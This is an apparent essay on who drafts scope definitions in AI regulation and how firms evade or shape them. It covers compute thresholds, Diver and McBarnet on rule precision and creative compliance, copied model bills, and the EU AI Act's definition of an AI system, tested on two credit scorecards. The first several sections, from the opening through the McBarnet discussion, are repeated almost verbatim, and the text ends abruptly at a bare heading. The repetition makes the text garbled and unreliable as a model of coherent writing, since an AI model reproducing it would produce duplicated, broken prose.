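# Who Writes the Definitions in AI Rules, and How Those Definitions Lead to Evasion or Overreach

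## What a definition does in a rule, and who gets to write it

Laws and regulations on artificial intelligence (AI) nearly always open with definitions. Some only explain a word. Others, called scope definitions, determine whom the rule binds. A duty to test "frontier models" or audit "automated decision tools" applies to a company only if its product meets the definition of that term. A company outside the definition is not subject to the rule's duties, fines or inspections.

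Lawyers and lobbyists fought over definitions that set a rule's scope long before anyone regulated AI. In the United States, they argued over which financial contracts count as swaps and how much a bank must hold in assets to face the strictest supervision. Regulators and manufacturers still dispute which fluorine compounds count as PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals. AI adds to the difficulty because the technology can change between the drafting of a bill and the day it takes effect, and because the companies that build the systems know far more about them than the officials who write the rules.

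### Four ways to draw the line

A drafter can define a category by technique, for example as any software that learns from data. Engineers can usually tell whether a product qualifies, but the technique may have little to do with the harm. A lender can reject an applicant as unfairly with a hand-written scoring formula as with a neural network, and a firm can leave the category by getting the same result with another method.

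Defining AI by its use ties the rule more closely to the harm. The rule then covers software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, however that software works. But what counts as a tool's use depends partly on how the tool is described, and a vendor can write into its contract that the tool only informs a human recruiter. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single use.

A definition can also set a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the developer (its number of employees), the cost of the model, the model itself (its score on a test of hacking skill, for instance) or its impact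 (how many people use it). American law has examples of each from outside AI. Consumer-safety law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. The lead limit measures the danger itself, but the ten-employee line measures how much paperwork a business can bear, and a workshop of nine people may be quite dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues think headcount would work badly for AI, because a small company such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build a hugely influential model, while a headcount line would cover large old firms in other industries that are only trying the technology out.

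Legislators most often base AI thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10^25. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's test scores only after building it and its number of users only after release. By then it is too late to require care over the training data.

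Finally, a legislature can let an authority name the members of a category, in a list or case by case. The European Union's AI Act combines this method with a numerical threshold. Models above a certain compute level are included by default, but the regulator may also weigh other criteria, such as how many businesses use a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model below the threshold. Companies can't easily escape this method by redesigning a product, since the regulator can name the new version too. But the method is less predictable, because a company cannot work out its status from the text, and much comes to depend on who can influence the regulator.

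### What a definition misses and what it catches by mistake

Suppose 1,000 systems are on the market and 50 of them do the harm that prompted a law. The drafters choose a definition that covers 100 systems, 40 of them harmful. The definition is under-inclusive because it misses 10 harmful systems, and over-inclusive because it burdens 60 that don't do that harm. Definitions are usually both. Widening this one to cover the missing 10 would probably bring in more harmless systems as well.

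After the rule takes effect, the makers of 15 of the 40 harmful systems redesign them so that they no longer fit the definition but still do much the same thing. This kind of evasion is usually lawful.

| | Systems caught | Harmful and caught | Harmful and missed | Harmless but caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule takes effect | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| After 15 redesigns | 85 | 25 | 25 | 60 |

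The rule at first covered 80% of the harmful systems and now covers half. The redesigns also lowered the share of covered systems that are harmful, from 40% to 29% (25 of 85). The makers of the 60 harmless systems, whose position has not changed, therefore have a better argument that the rule mostly burdens people whose systems do no harm and that legislators should narrow or repeal it.

If the 15 makers had also removed the harm, the same departures would count as the rule's success. Calling something evasion, or calling a definition too wide or too narrow, therefore depends on a view of what the rule was for. In practice, the drafter has no list of the 50 harmful systems. A firm that complains of overreach and a campaigner who complains of a loophole may agree about which products the definition covers but disagree about which it should cover.

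### Precise rules and vague ones

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 law review article, Diver tested whether more exact drafting could avoid these errors, using an American regulation that grounded airline pilots at 60. Diver compared three versions of the rule. The first bars pilots who have turned 60. The second bars pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third uses tables to show which combinations of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors disqualify a pilot.

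Everyone understands the birthday rule, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely and may leave some in the air who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to match the rule's purpose exactly, but two officials could apply it to the same pilot and disagree. The tables might sort pilots accurately, though they are laborious to use. Diver calls the three qualities at stake transparency (readers agree on the meaning), accessibility (people can apply the rule without much effort) and congruence (the results fit the policy). He doubted that any wording could achieve all three. If drafters add an exception to the birthday rule for especially fit pilots in their sixties, they must then define "fit", which raises the same problem again.

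Diver chose between versions by comparing their costs, adapting a scheme from *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974), an early attempt to treat the drafting of law as an economic problem. Exact wording costs less to apply but more to write, because the drafters need information about every kind of case and must settle their quarrels openly. Vague wording shifts the expense to the people who must later interpret it. Precision therefore suits rules that officials will apply thousands of times, and flexibility suits areas where putting someone in the wrong category does serious damage. Precise rules still produce mistakes, but the drafter makes them instead of the interpreter.

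Diver also thought that clear rules would discourage people from trying to get round them, since violations are easier to spot. The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet found something close to the opposite among businesses with good lawyers. Her paper *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), which draws partly on joint research with Christopher Whelan, describes "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. These businesses look for gaps in the text, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. I think the two views conflict less than they seem to, because Diver had in mind people who break rules and hide it, while McBarnet studied firms that arrange their affairs to stay within the letter of the rules.

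## What a definition does in a rule, and who gets to write it

Laws and regulations on artificial intelligence (AI) nearly always open with definitions. Some only explain a word, while others, called scope definitions, determine whom the rule binds. For example, a duty to test "frontier models" or audit "automated decision tools" applies to a company only if its product meets the rule's definition of those terms. A company outside the definition is not subject to the rule's duties, fines or inspections, however strict they are.

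Lawyers and lobbyists were fighting over scope definitions long before anyone regulated AI. In the United States they argued over which financial contracts count as swaps and how large a bank's assets must be for it to face the strictest supervision. Regulators and manufacturers still dispute which fluorine compounds count as PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals. AI poses added difficulties because the technology can change between the drafting of a bill and the day it takes effect, and because the companies that build the systems know far more about them than the officials who write the rules.

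### Four ways to draw the line

A drafter can define a category by technique, such as any software that learns from data. Engineers can usually tell whether a product qualifies, but the technique may have little to do with the harm. A lender can reject an applicant as unfairly with a hand-written scoring formula as with a neural network, and a firm that gets the same result by another method falls outside the category.

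Defining AI by its use ties a rule more closely to the harm. The rule then covers software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, however the software works. But a use depends partly on how it is described, and a vendor can write into its contract that the tool merely informs a human recruiter. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single use.

Rules can also use numerical thresholds to define whom they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model, the model itself (such as its score on a test of hacking skill) or its impact (such as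 how many people use it). American law has older examples from outside AI. Consumer-safety law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. The lead limit is based on the danger itself, while the ten-employee line is based on how much paperwork a business can bear, even though a workshop of nine people may be quite dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues think headcount would work badly for AI, because a small company such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build a very influential model, while a headcount line would cover large old firms in other industries that are only trying the technology out.

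Legislators most often base AI thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several US laws and bills set the line at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but it learns a model's test scores only after building it and its number of users only after release. By either point, it is too late to require care with the training data.

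Finally, a legislature can let an authority name what a definition covers, in a list or case by case. The European Union's AI Act combines this method with a numerical threshold. Models above a certain compute figure are covered by default, but the regulator may also weigh other criteria, such as how many businesses use a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model below the threshold. Companies cannot easily escape this method by redesigning a product, since the regulator can name the new version too. But the method is less predictable, because a company cannot work out its own status from the text, and much depends on who has influence with the regulator.

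### What a definition misses and what it catches by mistake

Suppose 1,000 systems of some kind are on the market and 50 of them do the harm that prompted a law. The drafters write a definition that covers 100 systems, 40 of them harmful. The definition is under-inclusive because it misses 10 harmful systems, and over-inclusive because it burdens 60 systems that don't do that harm. Widening it to cover the missing 10 would probably bring in more harmless systems.

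Once the rule takes effect, the makers of 15 of the 40 harmful systems redesign them to fall outside its wording while still doing much the same thing. This is evasion, and it is usually lawful.

| | Systems caught | Harmful and caught | Harmful and missed | Harmless but caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule takes effect | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| After 15 redesigns | 85 | 25 | 25 | 60 |

After the redesigns, the rule covers half of the harmful systems, down from 80%. The share of covered systems that are harmful has also fallen, from 40% to 29% (25 of 85). The makers of the 60 harmless systems, whose own position has not changed, therefore have a stronger argument that the rule mostly burdens people like them and that legislators should narrow or repeal it.

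If the 15 makers had also removed the harm, their departures would count as a success for the rule. Calling something evasion therefore requires a view about what the rule was for, and so does calling a definition too wide or too narrow. In practice, drafters have no list that identifies the 50 harmful systems. A firm that complains of overreach and a campaigner who complains of a loophole may agree entirely about which products the definition covers but disagree about which ones it should cover.

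### Precise rules and vague ones

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 law review article, Diver tested whether more exact drafting could avoid these errors, using an American regulation that grounded airline pilots at 60. He compared three versions of the rule. The first bars anyone past their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third uses tables to show which combinations of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors disqualify a pilot.

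Everyone understands the birthday rule, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely and may let some keep flying who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to match the rule's purpose, but two officials can apply it to the same pilot and disagree. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Diver calls the qualities at stake transparency (readers agree on the meaning), accessibility (people can apply the rule without much effort) and congruence (the results fit the policy). He doubted that any wording could achieve all three. If the drafter adds an exception to the birthday rule for especially fit pilots in their sixties, they must then define "fit", which raises the same problem.

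Diver chose between versions of a rule by comparing their costs, loosely adapting a scheme from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Exact wording usually costs more to write, because the drafters need information about every kind of case and must settle their disagreements openly, but it costs less to apply. Precision therefore suits rules that officials will apply thousands of times, and flexibility suits areas where putting someone in the wrong category does serious damage. Precise rules still lead to mistakes, but the drafter makes them instead of the interpreter.

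Diver also thought that clear rules would discourage people from trying to get round them, since violations are easier to spot. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet found something close to the opposite among businesses with good lawyers. Her *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), which draws partly on joint research with Christopher Whelan, describes "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. These businesses look for gaps in the text, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Diver had in mind people who break rules and hide it, while McBarnet studied firms that arrange their affairs to avoid breaking them.

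Her clearest example comes from company accounts. British law required a parent company to report its subsidiaries' debts and losses along with its own. Under the two tests in the Companies Act 1985, a firm was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. So a company would set up a new firm with two classes of shares, keep the ordinary shares, and have its bank take the preference shares. Neither owned more than half the equity, and each appointed half the directors, but the company's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The company ran the firm without meeting either test, and kept the firm's borrowing out of its own accounts.

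Financial firms in Britain avoided a tax on wages by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the tax to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, and the firms switched to fine wine.

Years later, in interviews she conducted before the 2008 banking crisis, bank lawyers described this work as an ordinary stage of product design. Traders find out what customers want, somebody does the pricing, and then the lawyers deal with the legal hurdles. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, concludes that any new regulation will meet a new circumvention. Interviews with large firms and their advisers over some 25 years are good evidence of how the practice works and of the attitude behind it. But they don't show what share of firms behave this way, so the claim about "any" new regulation may be too strong.

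### From model bill to the firm's own label

A definition rarely has one author. An interest group may write a model bill, a template for legislators to copy. A legislator introduces a text, and a committee amends it. An agency fills in the details by regulation and later explains them in guidance, and a standards committee turns some of them into technical tests. A company then reads the result and decides whether the definition covers its own product.

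Model bills favour organisations that can pay for drafting and then carry the same text from state to state. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, published an attempt to count how often American legislators copy them. Reporters gathered more than 2,100 model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews, along with nearly a million actual bills, most from 2010 to October 2018. A program compared each model with every bill that shared a keyword with it, looked for matching strings of six or more words, and scored each pair out of 100 by the length and number of matches. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the two newspapers counted only scores of 80 or more, where substantial stretches of text are the same.

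At least 10,000 bills met that threshold, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Over 4,000 of the copies benefited industry. The newspapers estimated that another 10,000 bills below the threshold were probably copies. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Copy, Paste, Legislate* entry, a separate tool that the Center built to find unknown model bills found shared language in about 60,000 bills, but the Center traced the origins of only dozens of them.

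Ten thousand copied bills in a million is one in a hundred, which is less dramatic than the reporters' description of the nation's largest special-interest campaign. The true share must be higher, since many groups keep their model bills private and the method misses borrowed ideas that have been reworded. A match shows only where a bill's text came from, not whether the bill is good. Liberal groups write model bills, as conservative and business groups do, and some copied bills toughened penalties for human trafficking or made voting easier for soldiers. One copied bill in five became law, but that figure is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary bills. The count also ends before the current wave of AI legislation.

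In interviews with more than 50 sponsors, half knew that their bill came from a model, while 20 did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had signed on to 72 copied bills based on short memos that left out the text and its origin. A Michigan senator introduced a bill to shield one company, Crown Cork & Seal, from asbestos claims it had inherited through a merger. He had worked on it with a lobbyist, and said of the company's side, "They had to do this in all 50 states." Defenders of using model bills say that legislators have always accepted drafts from outsiders and that voters can remove legislators who choose badly.

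When a legislator is drafting a bill, whoever brings finished text has the advantage. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that less experienced lawmakers copy more from model bills. A Minnesota professor made a similar point in the Star Tribune about his state, which has a part-time legislature and few researchers. Even Pennsylvania's non-partisan drafting office often copies from model bills, according to its director. In committee, lobbyists who follow a bill daily have the advantage. An amendment to a definition may change four words, and only people who have already worked out which products the definition covers will notice the effect.

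Large bodies also have a reason to leave definitions vague. As Diver points out, the more people who must agree, and the further apart their values, the harder it is to agree on exact wording, especially if fewer people will take part in working out the meaning later. Legislators can pass a bill with a loose phrase and let an agency decide what it means. US agencies usually publish a proposed regulation and invite comments from anyone, but a company with engineers, data and outside counsel can send far more useful comments than a tenants' group can.

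Agency staff write guidance even further from public view. It includes supervisory bulletins, opinion letters and answers to frequent questions. The law professor Patricia McCoy (2019) told a US Senate committee that federal law exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from the notice-and-comment procedure. Firms that deal with agency staff every week are best placed to raise the questions that guidance answers. Technical standards favour employers who can spare an engineer for years of meetings, and early wording in those standards can last a long time. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 official and technical documents, traced most regulatory and standards definitions, along with their ambiguities, to a handful of sources.

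The last approach is self-classification, which gives the company nearly every advantage because it knows its product and an outsider may not. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to check training compute if they can monitor the computers, but may have no way to observe the size of the training data. They point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies alone decide whether they were in scope, and to research that found "null compliance", in which a firm's silence may mean that it is exempt or that it is ignoring the law.

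### Why firms take part, and when that becomes capture

The best reason to let companies help write definitions is that they have knowledge the drafters need. Legislators and agency staff are mostly generalists, and drafting a good compute threshold requires knowing how much computation different products take and how to count synthetic training data, or distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Without the companies' help, the definition would probably be worse, covering ordinary software and missing the systems that worried people.

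But a company can use the same knowledge to work out exactly where the line should go to exclude its own products or include its competitors'. It has a strong incentive to disclose the facts that help it and withhold the others. Drafters need more of these facts to write a more precise rule, so making a rule less vague also makes them more dependent on the companies it regulates.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists and political scientists use the term regulatory capture when a rule or regulator comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone alleging capture should first give a defensible account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's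 interest, and then show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively to cause it. A company's participation in drafting proves none of this. For a scope definition, the useful evidence is the sequence of drafts, the letters and amendments that came between them, and a list of the products that each change excluded.

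## What counts as an "AI system": the OECD, the EU and the standards committees

Much of that evidence is public for the definition of an "AI system" in the EU's AI Act. The Act applies only to AI systems, apart from a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the first wording in April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament each adopted their own version, and the three institutions then negotiated the final text.

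### From a list of techniques to the word "infers"

The Commission began by defining AI by technique. Its draft covered software that was built with at least one method listed in an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that programmers have collected from specialists; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as data arrive), and search and optimisation methods. The Commission would have had the power to update the annex.

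The mixed entry caused much of the trouble. A shop that forecasts next month's sales uses statistics, and a delivery firm that plans its routes uses optimisation, so software that both had owned for years could have counted as an "AI system". Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, reports that critics mainly objected to the amount of conventional software the annex would have covered. Others worried that a fixed list would miss future techniques and that the Commission could not update it fast enough.

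The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) set out the governments' response. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, drafted the first compromise on the definition, and the Czech presidency wrote the final version a year later. The Council deleted the annex and dropped statistics as a separate category. It required an AI system to work with some autonomy and infer "how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also stated that a system running only on rules written by people was not AI.

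The Council removed less than it seemed to, because much of the mixed entry moved into machine learning. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before a law's articles, included logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation among the methods that machine learning uses. It also described learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, which is what a bank's statistician does when fitting a regression.

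BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' confederation, praised the Council's "focused" definition and urged governments to defend it in the coming negotiations. Lenders seem to have been less comfortable with it. In January 2023 the European Banking Federation and six other associations asked legislators to safeguard existing credit-scoring operations. Their joint statement, *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2023), aimed, according to its subtitle, to distinguish scoring techniques from artificial intelligence. The following month fourteen associations, including those of car makers, retailers and software firms, asked Parliament for a definition that industry recognised, followed the OECD's work and left out "non-AI tools", according to Insurance Europe's *Joint industry statement on the EU AI Act*.

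In 2019 the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The European Parliament moved to similar wording. By early March 2023, its draft covered machine-based systems that operate with varying autonomy and generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", according to Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament’s Position on the EU’s AI Act*. Mangin reports in *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that several of Parliament's political groups and some industry organisations had asked for alignment with the OECD.

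This is fairly good evidence that lobbying mattered, but it is less clear that industry got what it wanted. The operative sentence in Parliament's draft named no techniques and did not require the system to infer anything. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* described the result as broader than the Council's definition. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* called it the narrower option, closer to what conservatives wanted, while left-of-centre members had pushed for something wider. The two were presumably comparing it with different texts. The fourteen associations had asked in the same sentence for the OECD's definition and for the exclusion of non-AI tools, although nothing in the OECD's 2019 wording excluded such tools. People who wanted quite different boundaries could all support a definition "in line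 with the OECD". In June Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the bill, told the European Parliament (2023) that every political group had agreed to the definition.

Industry also wanted the OECD's wording for a reason that had little to do with escaping the Act. A company that sells in many countries saves money if they all define AI the same way. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, was still asking in October for a focused definition matching those of the OECD and NIST, the US standards agency.

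By then the OECD was rewriting its own text. The version its members approved in November 2023 dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, since a language model picks up some of its objectives in training. It added "content" to the outputs to make clear that generative AI was covered, and it mentioned that some systems adapt after release. It also required that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD gave technical reasons for each change, and also a strategic reason for making them then, which was to align with rule-making in the EU and Japan. Parliament had followed the OECD, and the OECD revised its definition partly with the EU in view. The EU's negotiators then adopted the revised wording almost word for word as Article 3(1) of the Act. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weak evidence that either chose the right definition.

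### Seven elements and a payroll program

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act into seven elements. The European Commission issued them in draft in February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and adopted the final version that July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

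Most of the elements exclude so little that a payroll program can meet them, even if it only works out overtime from timesheets using rules an accountant wrote. An AI system must be machine-based, and any program is. The Commission would accept quantum computers and even biological ones. The system must be designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy". For the Commission, it is enough that a person supplies the input and the system then generates an output that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly, as when a clerk types in the hours and the program calculates the pay. Adapting after release is optional, because the wording is that a system "may" do so. The system must have explicit or implicit objectives, and paying people correctly is an explicit one. Its outputs must be things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and a sum payable is at least close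 to a decision. The outputs must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, and the sum payable affects how much money leaves a bank account.

The payroll program fails the remaining requirement, that the system "infers". Recital 12 of the final Act, which explains the definition, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". Poretschkin, following the law professor Philipp Hacker, treats inference as the decisive feature because conventional software can satisfy all the others. Reading the Commission's remark about outputs that nobody "exactly specified" as a second barrier to rule-following programs would make autonomy mean the same thing as inference.

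The word "infers" has to separate AI from ordinary software, even though it has at least two technical meanings. Engineers usually say that a model infers when they run it on new data. The OECD's explanation is similar: a system infers how to generate outputs when it computes an output by putting the input through models and their underlying algorithms. A payroll program arguably does that too. The Commission, relying on recital 12, looks mainly at whether developers built the system with techniques that derive a model or algorithm from data, or that reason from encoded knowledge. The EU and the OECD share a sentence, but the EU relies mostly on its recital to exclude ordinary software, so a country that copied only the sentence would probably end up with a wider definition.

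### Systems that infer and still fall outside

The Commission then made exceptions. It accepted that some systems "have the capacity to infer in a narrow manner" but said they may still fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It described four groups. The first improves or speeds up established optimisation methods, as when a weather model uses machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds. The second does basic data processing, such as displaying sales figures on a dashboard. The third uses classical heuristics, as in a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules. The fourth makes simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

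The exceptions deal with the old complaint about conventional software, and few people would want these products put through rules designed for hiring software or medical devices, but the Commission's reasons for the exceptions are inconsistent. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. The Commission wrote that models such as linear and logistic regression have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. As Poretschkin points out, the two statements cannot both be right. The Commission also treated a system's ability to adapt as optional when it explained the article, yet it excluded these systems partly because their ability to adjust is limited. And it listed "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that enable inference, two pages before it excluded the chess program, which works by search.

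The Commission's guidelines treat a system's use in a "consolidated manner for many years" as a sign that it does only basic data processing. Long use may well show that engineers understand a method, but it is much weaker evidence that the method treats people fairly. The test also helps established firms with old systems more than newcomers doing the same thing by newer means.

The Commission also did not address the distinction between an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, although the Act gives different duties to the makers of each. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms in their review, but only 43 of AI models. For neural networks, they suggest defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

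Lawyers at Linklaters, in a note republished by Conventus Law, wrote that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey" but doubted that this mattered much, because the Act's heavy duties apply only to a few categories, and the sophisticated software in those categories will usually be an AI system on any reading. This seems right for most products, and the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements at all. Credit scoring is an exception, because the Act names it as a high-risk use and lenders often do it with logistic regression.

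### One credit score, built two ways

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as whether a borrower will repay. The statistician chooses which facts about the borrower to use, and the formula gives each a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x stands for the facts, w for their weights and b for a constant. Training finds the values of w and b that best fit the records of past borrowers. Lenders usually turn the result into a scorecard, a table of the points given for each fact, so that a clerk or an applicant can see where a score came from.

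Whether this counts as inference depends on how much the data must decide. Poretschkin separates five levels:

| Level | What the data decide | Example | Inside the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since people fix the whole rule | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Plain logistic regression | Disputed |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression with automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
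| 3 | The structure of the rule itself | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | The structure, and the features it works on | Deep neural networks | Yes |

If the Commission meant to exclude regression, level 1 falls outside the definition. But a statistician who fits weights to past loans has, in an ordinary sense, derived a model from data, and on that reading level 1 falls within it. The Council's 2022 recital would have settled the matter because it named logistic regression, but the final Act doesn't. The Commission's sentence can also be read to exclude only systems that speed up or approximate regression, not regression itself.

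Poretschkin then built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, after removing age and number of dependants on ethical grounds. For the semi-automated card, a decision tree chose where to divide each variable, such as income, into bands. A program added variables one at a time as long as each improved the predictions by a set amount. For the manual card, people drew the bands and picked the variables. Both cards ended with a logistic regression. Poretschkin puts the semi-automated card at level 3, because the data shaped its structure, and the manual card at level 1.

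The cards perform almost identically. The chance that a card ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter is 0.852 for the semi-automated card and 0.850 for the manual one. The gap is somewhat larger on average precision, which is more sensitive to how well a card finds the rare defaulters (0.374 against 0.360). The cards also treat applicants alike. For example, both use the same bands for payments that were 30 to 59 days late. An applicant with no such payments gets 8 points on either card, and one with two or more gets −28 on the semi-automated card and −29 on the manual one. Every 20 points doubles the estimated odds of repayment, so having two or more of these late payments rather than none divides the odds by about 3.5 on the semi-automated card and 3.6 on the manual one.

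An applicant would hardly notice which card the lender had used, yet one is an AI system and the other may not be. Poretschkin concludes that merging two similar bands after the program has drawn them leaves the card at level 3, but that replacing the program's bands with human ones removes the capability to infer. A lender that wants to stay outside the Act would therefore need analysts to redraw the bands and choose the variables themselves, and in this experiment it would lose very little accuracy by doing so. The loss might be larger on commercial data, which usually have more variables for a program to use.

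I'm also not convinced that the manual card is so different in kind. Its makers looked at default rates for each band and kept moving the boundaries to increase a statistical measure of predictive power, within limits set by good practice. The decision tree did roughly the same search automatically, so the test seems to favor a lender that employs a person to do it.

The lenders' case still has some merit. A scorecard is a table that anyone can read, banking supervisors have long accepted them, and people check each step. Opaque models, which worry regulators most, lack these qualities. But this is an argument about how strict the duties for a simple scorecard should be. The Act lists credit scoring because of how a refusal affects the applicant, whatever method produced it.

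### What the standards committee can decide

Suppose a lender accepts that its scorecard is an AI system and that the high-risk duties apply. The Act requires suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, among other things, but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that detail. The Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and the two bodies gave the work to a joint technical committee, JTC 21.

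The committee drafts a standard, national standards institutes vote on it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that the company meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but must then make the whole case for compliance themselves. Most will probably follow the standard, which gives the committee considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

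National institutes choose the experts who attend, and employers who can spare staff usually have an advantage. EU law lets groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses take part, but the national institutes cast the votes.

The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards don't arrive, though the Council limited the Commission's discretion to do so in the 2022 text. JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

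The presumption of conformity applies to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its obligations for general-purpose models, but not to the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). A lender therefore can't prove that its scorecard is outside the Act by pointing to a standard, and JTC 21 can't bring the scorecard in by mentioning regression. A vocabulary standard can still affect how engineers read the law. The Commission stated that its account of inference does not contradict ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms. That standard defines inference as reasoning "by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and notes that in AI a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. By that definition the payroll program also infers, since it derives the overtime due from the hours worked and the accountant's rules.

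## High-risk uses and general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

A credit scorecard that counts as an AI system also falls into the high-risk category, which carries the AI Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. The category covers AI that works as a safety component in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It also covers AI with particular uses that legislators listed in the Act's Annex III. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, keep technical records, and meet requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight.

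### The uses in Annex III

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it also serves one of the specific uses listed there. In employment, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, those uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Booking interview rooms is not on the list. The Commission can add or remove uses under certain conditions, but a regulator can't treat an unlisted use as high-risk just because it resembles a listed one.

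Some gaps in the list of high-risk uses look odd given the harm those uses can cause. The list covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. It covers credit scores for "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment that May, a tool that scores a sole trader on business data alone does not evaluate a natural person. Neither does a tool that assesses a company owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. One reason to treat these tools differently is that a shop's takings reveal less about its owner than personal bank records do. But being unable to borrow for a new van may affect a self-employed plumber as much as being refused a personal loan.

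### The filter

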